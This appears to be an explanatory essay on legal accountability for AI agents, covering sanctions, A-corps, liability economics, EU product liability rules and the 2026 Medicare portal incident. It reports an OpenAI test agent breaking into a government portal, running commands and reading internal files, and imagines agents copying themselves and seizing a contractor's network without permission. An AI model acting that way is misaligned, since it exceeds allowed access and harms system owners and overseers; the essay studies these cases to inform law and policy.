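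A sanction can influence an actor only if the actor that suffers it also makes the next decision. A person's body guarantees this, but nothing guarantees it for an AI agent. If a judge told a language model that it had lost $1,000, its weights would not change, and its next conversation would start without any record of the fine unless someone added one. The owner could also delete a sanctioned agent and start an identical copy within seconds. If twenty copies were running, a sanction on one would not affect the other nineteen.

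It may also be unclear which agent to sanction. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that asks an agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's connection without permission. When the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the change.

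They distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. Thin identity connects each action to a responsible human, while thick identity picks out a lasting agent with stable goals, which a sanction could influence. To supply both, they propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its legal acts would carry a secure digital certificate, so anyone could trace the act to the company and its owners.

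Thick identity is supposed to emerge from competition for resources. Agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. If an A-corp had to pay damages, its managers would lose both, so they would share control only with systems whose goals matched their own. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and close. Those that survived would behave like single agents that respond to fines.

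This prediction concerns agents that pursue goals over long periods, and may not apply to a model that finishes a task and stops. It also requires the A-corp to have enough to lose. Suppose a fraud would bring in $500 and the authorities catch one fraud in ten. A fine must then exceed $5,000 for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. If the A-corp owns $1,000 before the fraud, a court can take at most $1,500, so the expected loss is only $150. An owner could exploit this by setting up a hundred A-corps with few assets. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would make both agents and their owners easier to hold to account.

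An escrow fund, money that a third party holds until agreed conditions are met, would solve part of this problem. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and others, proposes one, among other ways to make agents answerable without first deciding whether they are conscious. A victim who can claim on the fund can be compensated even if the agent has vanished. Whether the threat of losing the money would also change the agent's behaviour depends on the agent. The threat would matter to whoever put up the money, who could choose a safer agent next time.

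Blycha and colleagues are more sceptical about sanctions. An adult who breaks the law bears the consequence, remembers it and adjusts, and a company can do the same because people make its decisions. In November 2026 they wrote that a sanction after the event has "no demonstrated effect" on an AI agent's next act, because developers do not systematically retrain models on the legal consequences of what they do. This claim has not been tested experimentally, and its supporters are proposing their own registry as the remedy. But it is consistent with tests on exam questions, in which most models barely changed their behaviour when a prompt threatened a large penalty. A developer could turn past sanctions into training examples, but the sanctions would then depend on the developer to affect the model.

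### What designers can build in now

Designers can already make it easier to find out what happened, who was responsible and how to put it right, even if fines don't deter the agents themselves.

The first requirement is to identify who is responsible for an agent. Blycha and colleagues describe two payment agents, one working for a bank and the other for a corporate customer. Their access keys prove that each may connect to the other's systems, but not how much either may spend, because that limit is in a contract that neither agent can read. If the companies later dispute a payment, they may be unable to establish whether anyone authorised it. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that would tie every agent to a responsible person or company without publishing the name, and software that would check each act against the agent's written authority before allowing it. They have begun simulations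 to compare the registry with existing controls, but have not yet reported results.

Records are useful only if someone makes them as the agent acts and keeps them where the agent can't alter them. They can explain an action better than the agent's own account does. If ordinary code acts after comparing a 3% estimate with a 1% threshold, a record of those two numbers shows the actual reason for the action. For a language model, a record can show what the model read and which commands it sent, but not why it chose them.

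An appeal needs a person with the power to reverse the decision, and it helps little if the harm continues while the case waits. It also depends on people coming forward. Suppose a benefits program makes 50 wrong decisions, 40% of the people affected appeal, and 90% of their appeals succeed. The agency corrects 18 of the errors and leaves 32 uncorrected. It can correct more by using the successful appeals to find similar cases, including those of people who never appealed.

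It can also be unclear who inside a company is accountable. The EU's code of practice requires developers of general-purpose AI models to assign four responsibilities for very large risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking independently that the arrangements work (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Companies must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power to do the job.

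### How liability changes a design

Liability can make a developer treat other people's losses as its own costs. Suppose a coding agent would do $1 million of expected harm a year without any safeguards, and its developer can add four, in this order:

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Expected harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A delay before deletion | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Separate backups | $100,000 | $250,000 |
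| Extra testing | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| A second round of testing | $100,000 | $50,000 |

A developer that cares only about money buys any safeguard that costs less than the liability it avoids. If the developer pays for all the harm, the first three safeguards are worth buying. If it pays for half, extra testing costs $100,000 but saves it only $75,000, so it is no longer worth buying.

| Share of the harm the developer pays | Spending on safeguards | Remaining expected harm | Total cost to everyone |
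|---|---|---|---|
| All | $250,000 | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| Half | $150,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

With full liability, the choice that costs the developer least also has the lowest total cost for everyone. The developer still skips the second round of testing, because it costs more than the harm it prevents. As with Railway's 48-hour delay, the agent itself doesn't need to represent any of these losses.

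The result depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. If a court considers the first three safeguards reasonable, a developer under negligence will also buy all three, since stopping at two would cost it $150,000 in safeguards and $250,000 in expected damages. But the victims then bear the remaining $100,000. Negligence also gives the developer less reason to limit how many agents it deploys, because it pays nothing for harm done by agents with reasonable safeguards.

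Both rules assume that courts can measure the harm and that victims sue. If only one victim in five sues, a developer under strict liability pays for about a fifth of the harm and will add only the delay. Holding developers liable for only one kind of error can also distort the design, much as liability leads doctors to practice defensive medicine.

### Losses too large to pay

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 million runs a system with a 0.1% chance each year of doing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the company can lose at most $50 million, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year. A safeguard that halves the risk for $200,000 a year would prevent $500,000 of expected harm, but would save the company only $25,000. It won't buy the safeguard, even though the law makes it fully liable.

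Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. An insurer that covers the whole billion has to charge about $1 million a year, or $500,000 if the company installs the safeguard, so the company saves $300,000 after paying for the safeguard. This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is installed. Otherwise it will charge the same premium either way, and the company will lose even the $25,000 incentive it had without insurance.

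Insurers also have to know the risk. By the rule of three, a thousand years of combined experience without a disaster shows only that the yearly risk is probably below 0.3%, three times the figure in the example. Shared software can also cause many claims at once. An insurer with a thousand house-fire policies expects a few claims a year, but a flaw in one widely used model could lead to claims from a thousand customers on the same day. A state could cover losses above a certain size, but taxpayers would then bear them, and the developer would again have less reason to prevent them. Money also can't repair the loss when someone dies, though it can support the family and deter the next mistake.

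Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability without a practical way to manage and insure it could discourage people from using agents at all. That would be a bad outcome where the agents do more good than harm. But if a company can't afford a premium that reflects the harm, the agent may be doing more harm than good.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

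Most people would find it hard to prove a defect in a neural network, so courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence. In some circumstances, such as when the company refuses to disclose it, courts will presume a defect unless the company disproves it. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates also can't escape liability by arguing that an update introduced the defect after the sale.

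The directive partly closes Matthias's gap. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), courts deciding whether a product is defective will consider its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence under tight conditions.

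The rules omit many of the losses that agents cause. They cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Only individuals can claim. PocketOS and the car-rental firms would therefore get nothing under the directive for their lost bookings. Similarly, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells a money-handling agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people, but not for the money they lose.

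An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and some are late. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Germany had made significant progress by the end of October but Spain was at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that Ireland had not published a draft, though its government still expected to be on time. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules.

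The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law, partly because agents have caused incidents during testing, before they were sold. The European Parliament is divided. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," a Green member told Stanciuc for *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

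Italy has gone further on its own. A decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption that the system caused the harm, and the right to claim directly from the defendant's insurer, as Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending as part of an internal test, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes much of what followed, using emails and messages that the government later gave to parliament.

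| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
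| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |
| October | OpenAI and its rival Anthropic give evidence to parliament |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review |

OpenAI explained by email that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the direct implications minor. He was much angrier that OpenAI had delayed the notification and sent it to a public inbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification validating and investigating the facts.

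The agent's run had ended long before anyone noticed the breach, so the company had to answer for it instead. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the parliamentary inquiry into AI. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also told parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to do so. This breach came to light because OpenAI chose to look for such incidents and to tell the government about this one.

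The official account also changed as more records came out. In September, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the agent's contact with three other Australian websites "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The later timeline shows that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The government has not published the full review, so outsiders still can't check much of what it and OpenAI have said.

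OpenAI does not appear to have faced any legal penalty in Australia. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news report, the agent broke no current law. But Australia prohibits computer intrusion, and no court has considered the case. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In the United States, California sued OpenAI on 16 November over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state claims that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

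The responsibility gap also exists in criminal law, because many offences require someone to have known or intended what happened. OpenAI has said that the incident was unintentional. The review recommends considering a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, this would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would have to examine the company's precautions, but would not need to prove that anyone there knew what the agent was about to do.

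Albanese has also promised a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts that fines would work because AI companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". He therefore wants the people who run them to be criminally liable. But even a rich company has a reason to avoid a fine that costs more than prevention, so the size of the fine and the chance of having to pay it matter most. Walsh's objection is strongest if the legal maximum is far below what the company would save by being careless.

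Penalties can also discourage companies from reporting incidents. Suppose a company that reports a breach pays a $10 million fine, and one that stays silent has a 20% chance of being caught and paying the same fine. Silence then costs $2 million on average, which is less than reporting. To make reporting cheaper, the law would have to add a penalty of more than $40 million for concealment, because 20% of $50 million is $10 million. A lower fine for companies that report promptly would reduce the extra penalty needed. The Australian review recommends exploring legal protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, and the government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.
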